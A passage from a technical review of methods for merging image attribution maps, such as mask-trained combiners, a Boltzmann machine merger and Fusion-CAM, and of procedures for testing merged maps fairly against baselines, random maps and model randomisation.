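| Convolutional network | The maps as images | Human masks | Map of the object | Member maps and masks, plus up to 200 rounds of training | Member maps, plus one pass through the combiner |
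| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Each pixel's scores in all maps | None; it models how the maps vary together | Probability that a pixel matters | Probably none in advance | Member maps, plus a small fit |

### Regression on human masks

Zou and colleagues merged SHAP and Grad-CAM++ maps for a network that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia or Covid-19. As Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues describe the method in *NormEnsembleXAI*, it writes all the maps of one image as a single row of numbers and the image's mask as another row. The regression then learns to predict the second row from the first. In the standard form of kernel ridge regression, the prediction for a new image is

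merged map = Σᵢ αᵢ · Mᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the mask of training image i, and the weights αᵢ depend on how closely the new image's member maps resemble those of the training images. The merged map is therefore a weighted sum of training masks. Suppose two training masks have the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) over regions A to D, and a new image gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.2. The merged map is (0.7, 0.9, 0.2, 0). Region D scores zero even if it has the highest value in every member map, because both training masks are zero there.

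This probably explains the bias that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues noticed in the merged maps, which were brightest in the centre of the image and close to zero near the edges. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a sum of masks will usually be brightest there. The masks also contain no negative values, so the merged map cannot properly show evidence against the class.

The version with automatic image weights in the comparison gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the area of its mask, so that large objects do not dominate the fit.

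Fitting the regression took 0.97 seconds with 20 training images, compared with the 41.9 seconds reported earlier for 500. Memory is a tighter limit, because the program must load all maps and masks at once. Twelve maps of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 600,000 values per image, so 500 images need about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per value. The team also has to compute the member maps of every training image, which takes 26,000 passes for 500 images with a plain gradient, Grad-CAM and 50-step Integrated Gradients. After fitting, merging the maps of a new image takes less computation than one pass through an image network.

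### A convolutional combiner

*NormEnsembleXAI* suggested a convolutional network as an improvement because, unlike a regression on rows of numbers, it takes into account which pixels are neighbours. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues then built a combiner by adapting CE-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images. The combiner takes the member maps as input and is trained to increase the overlap between its output and the human mask.

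The experiments compare three ways of feeding in the maps. The first gives each explanation method its own encoder, a network that condenses a map into features, and concatenates the results. The second also uses separate encoders but adds their outputs. The third stacks all the maps as channels of one image and uses a single encoder. The table shows the overlap with the masks (IoU), averaged over many classifiers, classes and sets of maps, including one set that contained only the original image and no maps.

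| Design | Parameters with seven methods | IoU in training | IoU in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 866 million | 0.734 | 0.599 |
| Sum | 18 million | 0.504 | 0.407 |
| Channels | 18 million | 0.440 | 0.332 |

Concatenation clearly had the best IoU, although summing had a slightly lower test loss (0.379 against 0.405). The size of the concatenating network grows with the square of the number of methods. With seven methods, it has more than 30 times as many parameters as ResNet50, one of the classifiers it helps to explain.

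The networks learn one class at a time, which leaves few examples. If each class had ten masked images, as in the *NormEnsembleXAI* experiment, the 80/20 train-test split would leave eight for training. The gap between 0.734 and 0.599 would then be unsurprising. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that a dataset lacks variety, but the gaps may equally arise because the combiner is too large for its training set.

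The combiner's training algorithm, as printed, recomputes the member maps in each of up to 200 rounds. Storing the maps would avoid most of this computation, but training would then have to apply its random rotations and shifts to the stored maps. The researchers list the computation as a limitation.

### Finding the object or explaining the model

A combiner trained on masks learns to highlight the object, even if the classifier used something else. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by the hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. Every member map highlights the marker, but the radiologists' masks cover the lungs. The combiner learns to ignore the corner and highlight the lungs, because that reduces its training error. The merged map then looks sensible to a doctor, although the classifier relies on the marker.

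The results of Zou and colleagues are consistent with this concern. Three radiologists trusted the merged maps more than those of LIME, SHAP, a plain saliency map, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, with an average vote of 70.2%. But in a test of what happens without the highlighted areas, the merged maps did only about as well as the others. Even their agreement with the radiologists was moderate, with an IoU of 0.36.

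Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues use the combiner to test the classifier. If the combiner can reconstruct an object from the attribution maps alone, they infer that the classifier has probably learned to represent that object. Of the six networks, ResNet50 had learned the best representation by this test, although EfficientNet B0 classified images more accurately. The combiner had the most trouble with dining tables and grand pianos. Such results could show developers which classes need more or better training images.

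However, a map can show an object's outline without showing anything the classifier learned. The researchers tested this indirectly by setting one member map at a time to zero in a trained combiner for ResNet50:

| Map removed | Fall in IoU |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.096 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.048 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.014 |
| Occlusion | 0.012 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.004 |
| LIME | 0.000 |
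| Integrated Gradients | −0.001 |

The two most useful maps come from the edge-tracing methods that failed the parameter randomisation test. The combiner found the object about as well from seven maps as from the original image. The researchers conclude that maps could replace images where privacy matters. A less favourable reading is that the maps contain so much of the image that the combiner can simply outline the object.

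One way to settle this would be to randomise the classifier's weights, compute new maps and train a new combiner on them. If the new combiner still found the object, its success would be weak evidence of what the classifier had learned. In the published randomisation test, the combiner did better than guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM when it merged three methods, but scored low with four.

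Shapley value sampling, occlusion and LIME all run the model many times, but in the same table, removing any one of them barely changed the result, so leaving one out could reduce computation. Removing all three could have a larger effect, because when only one is removed, the other two may make up for it.

### A combiner without masks

Borisov and colleagues avoid the problem with masks by learning only from the member maps. They assume that each pixel either matters or doesn't, and that every method gives a noisy indication of which. A restricted Boltzmann machine represents this with one visible unit for each method and one hidden unit h for the unknown truth. If xₙ is the pixel's score in map n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the merged score is

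P(h = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σₙ wₙxₙ)))

Training sets the weights wₙ and the constant b so that the machine assigns a high probability to the combinations of scores in the maps. Methods whose scores rise and fall together get large weights. Suppose b is −2 and three methods have weights 3, 3 and 0.1. A pixel that scores 0.8 in the first two maps and 0 in the third gets a merged score of 0.94, while one that scores 0 in the first two and 0.8 in the third gets 0.13.

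With seven methods, the machine has 15 parameters. Borisov and colleagues write that they train one for each pixel, but a single pixel in an image provides only one training example. More likely, they train a new machine for each image, using all its pixels as examples. This takes little computation and no passes through the model being explained.

The machine's training doesn't determine which state of the hidden unit means "important". Swapping the two states and changing the weights to match describes the data equally well but turns the map into its negative. One remedy is to compare the most and least important 5% of pixels with the plain average of the maps, and reverse the merged map if they strongly disagree. The other is to score both versions on a quality measure and keep the better one. This requires extra passes and favors the merged map if the same measure is then used to evaluate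 it.

Borisov and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, using a ResNet18:

| Map | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ | IROF ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Plain average | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| AGG-Var | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Boltzmann machine, compared with average | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Boltzmann machine, better-scoring version | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

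The Boltzmann machine clearly beat the plain average on deletion and IROF but not on insertion. LIME alone beat the Boltzmann machine on insertion and matched it on IROF, so the claim that the merger outperforms popular methods is too broad. Borisov and colleagues suspect that the insertion results suffered because they removed all negative scores before merging.

The Boltzmann machine has the clearest advantage over plain averaging when many of the maps are useless. When the researchers added 15 maps of random noise to five real ones, the plain average gave three-quarters of its weight to noise. The Boltzmann machine could largely ignore the noise maps because they did not vary with any others, and its merged maps stayed more legible. The evidence consists of example images, though, and few teams would merge mostly random maps.

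The method's theory requires the maps' errors to be independent, as with the voting rules. Borisov and colleagues say that aggregation can work well in practice even when this assumption fails. But the hidden unit captures whatever the maps have in common, which may be an error. The seven methods they combined include Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which are closely related, and they also added the original image to the ensemble.

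### Fusion-CAM step by step

A merging method can also adapt to each image without training. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) merges a gradient-based map, usually Grad-CAM, with a map made by masking the image, usually Score-CAM. Grad-CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, while Score-CAM covers more of it but with less precise boundaries.

Let G be the Grad-CAM map, R the Score-CAM map and f(x) the network's score for the class. The procedure has five steps:

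1. Set the lowest 10% of values in G to zero to remove background noise.
2. Multiply the image by each map, so that only the highlighted parts remain visible, and compare the class score with that of a black image: β_G = f(G ∘ x) − f(black) and β_R = f(R ∘ x) − f(black).
3. Use these differences as weights to combine the maps: M = β_G · G + β_R · R.
4. Compute β_M for the combined map in the same way, and let L₁ = β_M · M and L₂ = β_R · R.
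5. At each pixel, measure the similarity S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂| and compute the final score F = S · max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) · (L₁ + L₂)/2.

Where L₁ and L₂ are similar, the last formula gives a value close to their maximum. Where they conflict, it moves towards their average. It simplifies to

F = max(L₁, L₂) − (L₁ − L₂)²/2

Fusion-CAM takes the larger of two values and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.02 and the result is 0.78. With 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.58, still above the average of 0.50. Dekdegue and colleagues say that the formula reinforces agreement, but two values of 0.6 give a result of 0.6, no higher than either input.

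The final step also compares two maps that aren't independent, because M already contains R. The example below uses β_G = 0.4, β_R = 0.6 and β_M = 0.8.

| Region | G | R | M | L₁ | L₂ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

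Score-CAM and Grad-CAM disagree about regions B and C. The formula gives B, which Score-CAM strongly highlights, a final score of 0.60, and C, which Grad-CAM strongly highlights, a score of 0.22. Part of this gap comes from Score-CAM's larger weight. The last step widens it because L₁ and L₂ both contain Score-CAM's evidence, while only L₁ contains Grad-CAM's.

The method builds on *UnionCAM* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also removes noise from a gradient-based map and combines it with a region-based one. UnionCAM then keeps either the combined map or the region-based map, depending on which gives the higher confidence. Dekdegue and colleagues object that this choice discards valid evidence from the rejected map, so they blend the two maps at each pixel instead.

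### Quality and running time

Dekdegue and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet50 with 2,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they multiplied the image by the map and ran the network on the result. Average drop is the mean percentage by which confidence falls, counting any rise as zero. The next column gives the share of images for which confidence rises. The table also includes Group-CAM, a faster relative of Score-CAM that masks the image with groups of similar feature maps instead of single ones.

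| Map | Average drop ↓ | Confidence rises ↑ | Insertion ↑ | Deletion ↓ | Insertion minus deletion ↑ | Seconds per image ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32% | 30.15% | 61.19 | 18.23 | 42.96 | 0.028 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29% | 32.25% | 65.48 | 17.86 | 47.62 | 0.498 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13% | 32.85% | 64.90 | 21.13 | 43.77 | 4.036 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34% | 38.00% | 65.69 | 21.08 | 44.61 | 5.848 |
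| Fusion-CAM | 13.25% | 42.25% | 67.12 | 19.26 | 47.86 | 4.219 |

Fusion-CAM had the lowest average drop and raised confidence most often. It also had the lowest average drop on five other datasets, four of which contain photographs of plant leaves, and on two other networks. The improvement over Union-CAM was large on VGG16 (11.49% against 15.03%) but small on MobileNet (29.60% against 30.64%).

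However, average drop favours broad maps. A map that gives every pixel a score of 1 leaves the image unchanged and has a perfect average drop of zero. Fusion-CAM stays close to the maximum of its two inputs, so it tends to produce broad maps. It also computes its weights in the same way that average drop tests a map, by multiplying the image by the map and measuring the class score. On insertion minus deletion, which ignores the size of the pixel scores, Fusion-CAM's lead over Group-CAM almost disappears (47.86 against 47.62). Grad-CAM and Group-CAM both beat it on deletion.

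The researchers also added the steps one by one. Simply summing Grad-CAM and Score-CAM gave an average drop of 17.96%, better than either map alone. Removing noise from this sum lowered the drop to 17.10%, while weighting the maps instead lowered it to 15.26%. The full procedure reached 13.25%. The noise step may matter little because Grad-CAM's ReLU already sets many pixels to zero. If these make up more than a tenth of the map, removing the lowest 10% changes nothing.

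On an Nvidia RTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Fusion-CAM took 28% less time than Union-CAM but about 150 times as long as Grad-CAM. Score-CAM accounts for about 96% of Fusion-CAM's time. On a ResNet50, Score-CAM needs 2,048 passes, while the fusion adds only four, one for each of the three maps and one for the black image.

Someone who already uses Score-CAM can therefore add the fusion with less than 0.2 seconds of extra computation per image. Fusion-CAM is a poor substitute for someone who uses Grad-CAM because it is fast, since Group-CAM gives nearly the same insertion and deletion result in an eighth of the time. Fusing Grad-CAM with Group-CAM might take about 0.7 seconds, but Dekdegue and colleagues did not test this combination. They kept Score-CAM in all their variants and changed only the gradient-based map. Replacing Grad-CAM with one of its variants, Grad-CAM++ or XGrad-CAM, made the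 average drop on ImageNet slightly worse.

### Cheap estimates that guide costly methods

Fusion-CAM runs its slow method in full on every image. A fast gradient estimate could instead give the slow method a starting point or show where to use it. Two recent papers do this for language models. They score model components and the connections between them rather than image pixels, but the trade-off between gradients and direct tests is the same.

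Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a particular task. The direct test replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a contrasting input and measures the effect. This takes one pass per connection. Gradients can estimate the effects of all connections together. Edge pruning trains a mask over the connections to find which ones the task depends on. It is more precise than the gradient estimates but takes more computation.

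Mondorf and colleagues used the gradient scores to set the starting values of that mask and then trained it for 1,000 steps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which summarises the competition's entries, gives faster convergence and more refined scores as the aims. The main measure was how well the selected circuit performs the task on its own, averaged over three combinations of model and task:

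| Method | Average circuit performance ↑ |
|---|---|
| Best single gradient method | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning started from gradient scores | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 |

Averaging three closely related gradient methods brought no overall gain. Adding edge pruning to the average did, but almost all of the gain came from one small model, GPT-2, where the score rose from 1.89 to 2.37. The average of all four only matched the best gradient method on a second measure, how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The comparison leaves out edge pruning without the gradient start, so it doesn't show how much computation the start saved.

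Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, spend a fixed number of exact measurements more carefully. Their method, Guided-AP, first estimates the effect gᵢ of every component with one gradient pass. It then measures the true effect Δᵢ of two groups: a small sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and the components with the largest estimates. Measured components keep their exact values. For all the others, the method corrects the estimate by the median error in the sample:

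corrected effect = gᵢ + median(Δⱼ − gⱼ)

If the sample's errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, every unmeasured estimate rises by 0.2, and the single large error has no effect. This correction works when most errors have the same sign. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that used the same running time only to check the largest estimates.

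The idea carries over to occlusion. For a patch p and a fill x′, the gradient estimate of the occlusion score is

φₚ ≈ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, summed over the pixels in p

In the earlier occlusion example, one forward and backward pass estimates the effect of covering each of the 484 patches. A team could then cover 100 of them, some with high estimates and some chosen at random, and use the results to correct the other estimates. This would take the equivalent of about 102 forward passes instead of 484. The resulting map would also have a clearer meaning than an average of a gradient map and an occlusion map, because every score would estimate the effect of covering a patch.

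Neither paper tests this on images, where the median correction may help less. If most patches show background that barely affects the prediction, the median error will be close to zero even when the estimates for the important patches are badly wrong. Most of the benefit would then have to come from measuring the important patches, but saturation can give those patches low gradient estimates.

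## Testing a merged map

Published tests of mergers often use weak baselines, or score a map with the same kind of measure that shaped it. A team that wants to know whether a merged map is worth its passes on its own model can avoid both problems with this procedure:

1. Fix the measures, regions, fill values and baselines before computing any scores. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that people can manipulate the results of explanation tests through such settings.
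2. Split the images into two sets. Use the first to choose the members, the normalisation, the merging function and the best single method, and keep the second for the final comparison, so that no choice benefits from hindsight.
3. Compare the merged map with that best single method, and with one method given the same number of passes. The second comparison separates the effect of merging from the effect of extra computation.
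4. Include a random map. If it scores as well as the merged map, the score is no evidence for the merger.
5. Use at least one measure that played no part in setting the weights, because a map fitted to a measure will tend to do well on it.
6. Randomise the model's parameters, repeat the whole merger and check that the map changes.
7. Alter the images slightly and check that the map stays similar wherever the prediction does.
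8. Show the spread of the members beside the merged map, because an average hides their conflicts.

### The best member and the equal-cost method

The average member is too easy to beat, as the results of Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues showed.

Choosing the best member on the test images creates the opposite bias, against the merged map. Suppose ten methods are equally good, and each method's mean score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest-scoring method will appear about 0.015 better than it is, so a merged map with a true lead of 0.01 would seem worse. Choosing the method on separate images removes this bias.

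Confirming a small lead also takes many images. If the difference between two maps' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, its average has a standard error of 0.010 over 100 images and 0.002 over 2,500.

For the equal-compute comparison, the team has to count the passes used to fit the weights as well as those used to make the maps. The table uses the earlier example of merging a plain gradient, Grad-CAM and 50-step Integrated Gradients, with 50 trials to fit the weights.

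| Weights | Equivalent forward passes | SmoothGrad copies for the same computation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 104 | 52 |
| Fitted for faithfulness | 154 | 77 |
| Fitted for stability | 5,304 | 2,652 |

Using 2,652 copies instead of 52 cuts SmoothGrad's sampling noise to about a seventh. A merged map with stability weights therefore has to outperform a much smoother map than the 50-copy version that most studies use.

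Most of the merger studies described above do not report a comparison at equal compute. Fusion-CAM happens to come close to one, because it spends nearly all of its running time on Score-CAM. It also beat Score-CAM on insertion minus deletion, so merging did help at a similar running time.

### How far the best method depends on the setting

A team can't rely on someone else's benchmark to pick the best single method. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026) compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. It used three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Each method's overall rank combines six measures of faithfulness, localisation and robustness.

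SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, fifth on CLIP and tenth on ViT-Base. (The paper gives the last two ranks as 7 and 11, but its ranks for those networks skip some numbers and run up to 12.) Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base, and occlusion came first on CLIP. Since CLIP and ViT-Base have similar architectures, how a network was trained probably matters too.

The ranking of methods also changed with the type of image. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad ranked best for eye images, guided backpropagation for skin images and the plain gradient for ultrasound. Different measures can give a method opposite ranks even on the same network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165).

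The exact ranks are less reliable than this broad pattern. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best of any method, but the scores in its supplement give Grad-CAM 4.50, behind guided backpropagation at 3.83. Guided backpropagation, which ranks first by that calculation, fails the parameter randomisation test. Two of the six measures also have the same value as each other for every method in the ImageNet tables, although one should depend on the network's confidence and the other on whether its prediction is correct. The average rank therefore seems to count one measure twice.

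Occlusion's sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 also looks doubtful. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the fixed sliding window, but the same window gave 0.467 on ViT-Base and 0.494 on CLIP. The benchmark includes no merged map, so it can't show whether merging would have given steadier results across these settings.

### What a random map can reveal

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* shows why a test should include a random map. One of its measures starts with a blurred image, restores the pixels that a map ranks highest, and tracks the class probability as the image regains information. On more than 1,300 brain scans, a random map scored 0.705, while the best real method, Score-CAM, scored 0.579. Without the random map for comparison, readers would have taken 0.579 as evidence for Score-CAM. On chest X-rays, the random map beat five of seven methods.

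The paper suggests that the random map may have kept critical regions by chance, but that effect should largely average out over so many scans. More likely, sharp pixels scattered over a blurred image give the network a rough view of the whole scan, while a compact map restores only one area. Score-CAM ranked first on a related measure that tracks accuracy instead of probability.

This problem also occurs with other measures and with non-medical images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tested several attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers, and found that common perturbation tests often distinguished poorly between the methods' maps and random ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that scored better than leading methods on existing measures.

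A map of random pixels also differs from a merged map in texture. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results, because the shape gives the network information. A fairer control is the merged map of a different image, which is just as smooth and probably just as centred but contains no information about the image under test. If the merged map beats random pixels but not this control, its advantage over random pixels may come from its shape.

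### Choosing another measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The measures are infidelity, sufficiency (how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted features remain; lower is better) and comprehensiveness (how far it falls when those features are removed; higher is better).

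Suppose that a classifier gives a car 0.7 points if at least one headlight is visible and 0.2 more for the badge. One explanation highlights the left headlight and another highlights the badge:

| Explanation | Score with only this part | Sufficiency ↓ | Score without this part | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left headlight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Badge | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

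The headlight scores higher on sufficiency, and the badge scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the headlight supports most of the classifier's score by itself, but the classifier can do without it as long as the other headlight is visible. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure must depend on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who wants to know which evidence is enough for a prediction should use sufficiency, while one who wants to know how much the score would fall without certain evidence should use comprehensiveness. The team should choose before it sees which measure gives its merger the better result.

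Agreement with human annotations can't replace either measure. Akter (2026) notes in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that when a map overlaps better with a lesion, this doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on clinically relevant evidence.

### Circular tests

Perturbation tests and perturbation-based methods both hide part of an image and record the change in the output. If the test hides single regions, an occlusion map made with the same regions and fill value already contains the test's results. In the four-region example, covering A, B, C and D one at a time lowers the score by 4, 5, 0 and 1. These are also the raw occlusion scores, so the occlusion map has zero error, and fitting the merge weights to the same trials would give it all the weight.

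Such a test also penalises maps that highlight features occlusion misses. For example, covering only one of the car's two headlights doesn't change the prediction, so a merged map that gives both headlights a high score counts as wrong, even though the prediction depends on them.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that perturbation tests mainly measure how similar an explanation method is to the test. It cites a benchmark whose creators acknowledged that LIME resembles their tests, which may skew the comparison. Completeness tests can be circular too, since Sarpong and Commey point out that any method that satisfies completeness passes them trivially. Averaging complete maps with the same baseline gives another complete map, but rescaling each map to a sum of 1 usually destroys completeness. The test would therefore mostly detect whether the team rescaled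 the maps.

The simplest remedy is for the test to hide different regions, in a different way, from the occlusion member. If that member covers 10 × 10 squares with grey, the test can blur random groups of segments of similar colour. The test then scores how well the occlusion map predicts the effects of changes that occlusion did not measure, including changes to several regions at once. But the test still hides parts of the image, so it may still favour methods that do the same.

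A second test, which adds slight noise to the whole image, favours a different family of methods because the plain gradient is close to optimal for tiny changes. When Kowsar and colleagues measured infidelity with random noise on ResNet-50, occlusion did worst (0.090) and SmoothGrad did best (0.075), but this gap is small compared with the variation between images. A merged map that does well on both kinds of test has stronger support than one that does well on only one.

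Tests with a known answer don't require hiding any part of the image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses unmodified images for which the correct evidence is known. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone trains into a network. For example, if a small sticker always makes the network predict "dog", a faithful map of that prediction should highlight the sticker. However, success on a planted rule doesn't guarantee success on the subtler evidence that the team's own model uses.

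If the team does use a deletion test, it can at least measure the room for improvement. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* recommends comparing the map's score with the score of a random removal order and the best score found by brute-force search. If the random order scores 0.50, the search 0.20 and the merged map 0.35, the merged map achieves half the possible improvement. A search that removes the most damaging region at each step takes 1,225 passes for 49 regions and 32,896 for 256 patches, so it is practical only for coarse regions or a few images.

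### Randomising the model

The randomisation test should cover the whole procedure, so the team has to recompute every member map on the randomised model and then merge them. If the team normally fits the merger's weights to each image, it should refit them for this test too.

A merged map can pass this test even though one of its members fails. Suppose five standardised maps are uncorrelated with one another. After randomisation, one stays exactly the same, as an edge detector's output would, and the other four become unrelated to their old versions. The old and new averages then have a correlation of 1/5, or 0.20, which looks like a pass. If two of the five maps are this same edge map, the correlation rises to 4/7, or about 0.57.

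The team should therefore look at each member's result as well as the merged map's. A low correlation for the merged map may only mean that the other members diluted the edge map. Removing the member that failed saves the passes needed to compute it and leaves more weight for maps that depend on the model.

### Nearly identical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested whether maps stay the same when medical images change slightly. The table shows the results for skin images with reduced contrast. Structural similarity is 1 if two maps look the same, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between them.

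| Network | Accuracy before and after | Similarity ↑, Grad-CAM++ | Similarity ↑, SmoothGrad | Distance ↓, Grad-CAM++ | Distance ↓, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 9.28 | 9.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 11.86 | 8.64 |
| VGG16 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 23.07 | 6.02 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 51.39 | 5.35 |

The maps often changed even though accuracy hardly did. On DenseNet121, Grad-CAM++ was more stable than SmoothGrad by similarity but less stable by distance. On ConvNeXt, SmoothGrad was more stable by both measures. The distances may partly reflect the maps' texture, because broad maps like Grad-CAM++'s have more high-scoring pixels that can change.

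Individual predictions can change even when accuracy stays the same, and a map should change when the prediction does. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore count only pairs of images with the same predicted class. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME on four networks and about 70,000 images, which they rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or covered with noise. Grad-CAM was the most stable in all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

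Its lead depends on the measure of stability. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's old and new maps was about 0.93, but the overlap between their 100 highest values was only 0.31. For Integrated Gradients, the paper reports a rank score of 0.603 and calls it moderate. That score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for unrelated maps, so 0.603 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21.

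Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably absorbs small changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also warn that a perfectly stable map can still highlight irrelevant features. The comparison also appears not to align rotated maps with the originals. A faithful map should rotate with the object, so a team should rotate the new map back before comparing it with the original.

The benchmark's figures for how many predictions stayed the same contradict each other. One table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet over the five kinds of change, but the highest values listed for each kind in another table average only 40.8%. Counting only unchanged predictions is still sound, and a team that does so should report how many pairs were left.

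### Showing the spread

A merged map can pass all these tests and still hide the complementary views it was meant to keep. In the normalised four-region example, region B has a mean of 0.33. The members' scores are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, but three scores of 0.33 would give the same mean. A second map showing the standard deviation at each region distinguishes these cases and needs no extra passes.

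| Region | Mean | Lowest to highest | Standard deviation | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.02 | All three methods consider it important |
| B | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.12 | Removing it matters more than its slope suggests, perhaps because of saturation |
| C | 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.12 | The slope is steep but covering it has no effect, perhaps because it resembles the fill |
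| D | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.10 | 0 | All three methods consider it weak |

B and C have almost the same spread, but occlusion gives the highest score in B and the lowest in C. Readers can use the spread to decide where to check the member maps, but only those maps show which method differs from the others. The viewer software should make them easy to open.

Related methods can share their mistakes, so a small spread does not mean the error is small. The spread also depends on the normalisation, so the team can compare it only between maps scaled in the same way.

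For a model ensemble, a team should show the spread between models separately from the spread between methods. In the retinal photograph from Ayhan and colleagues' study, two of five networks responded to a soft exudate. If those two gave it a score of 1 and the others gave it 0, the merged score would be 0.4, the same as if all five had given it 0.4. The standard deviation would be 0.49 in the first case and 0 in the second. With the spread between models shown separately, an ophthalmologist could see that the networks, not the explanation methods, disagree about the lesion.

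Whether people draw better conclusions from a merged map is a separate question. The radiologists in Zou and colleagues' study and the pathologists in Kallipolitis and colleagues' study judged how convincing the maps were, but their judgments don't show whether they could use the maps to spot a faulty model. A better test would resemble Yeh and colleagues' experiment, in which participants had to tell from a map which half of an image a model used. A hospital could train one network that relies on the lungs in an X-ray and another that relies on the marker in the corner, then ask doctors to use the maps to tell the networks apart. One group would see the merged map, another the member maps, and a third the merged map with its spread. None of the merger studies described above reports such a test.
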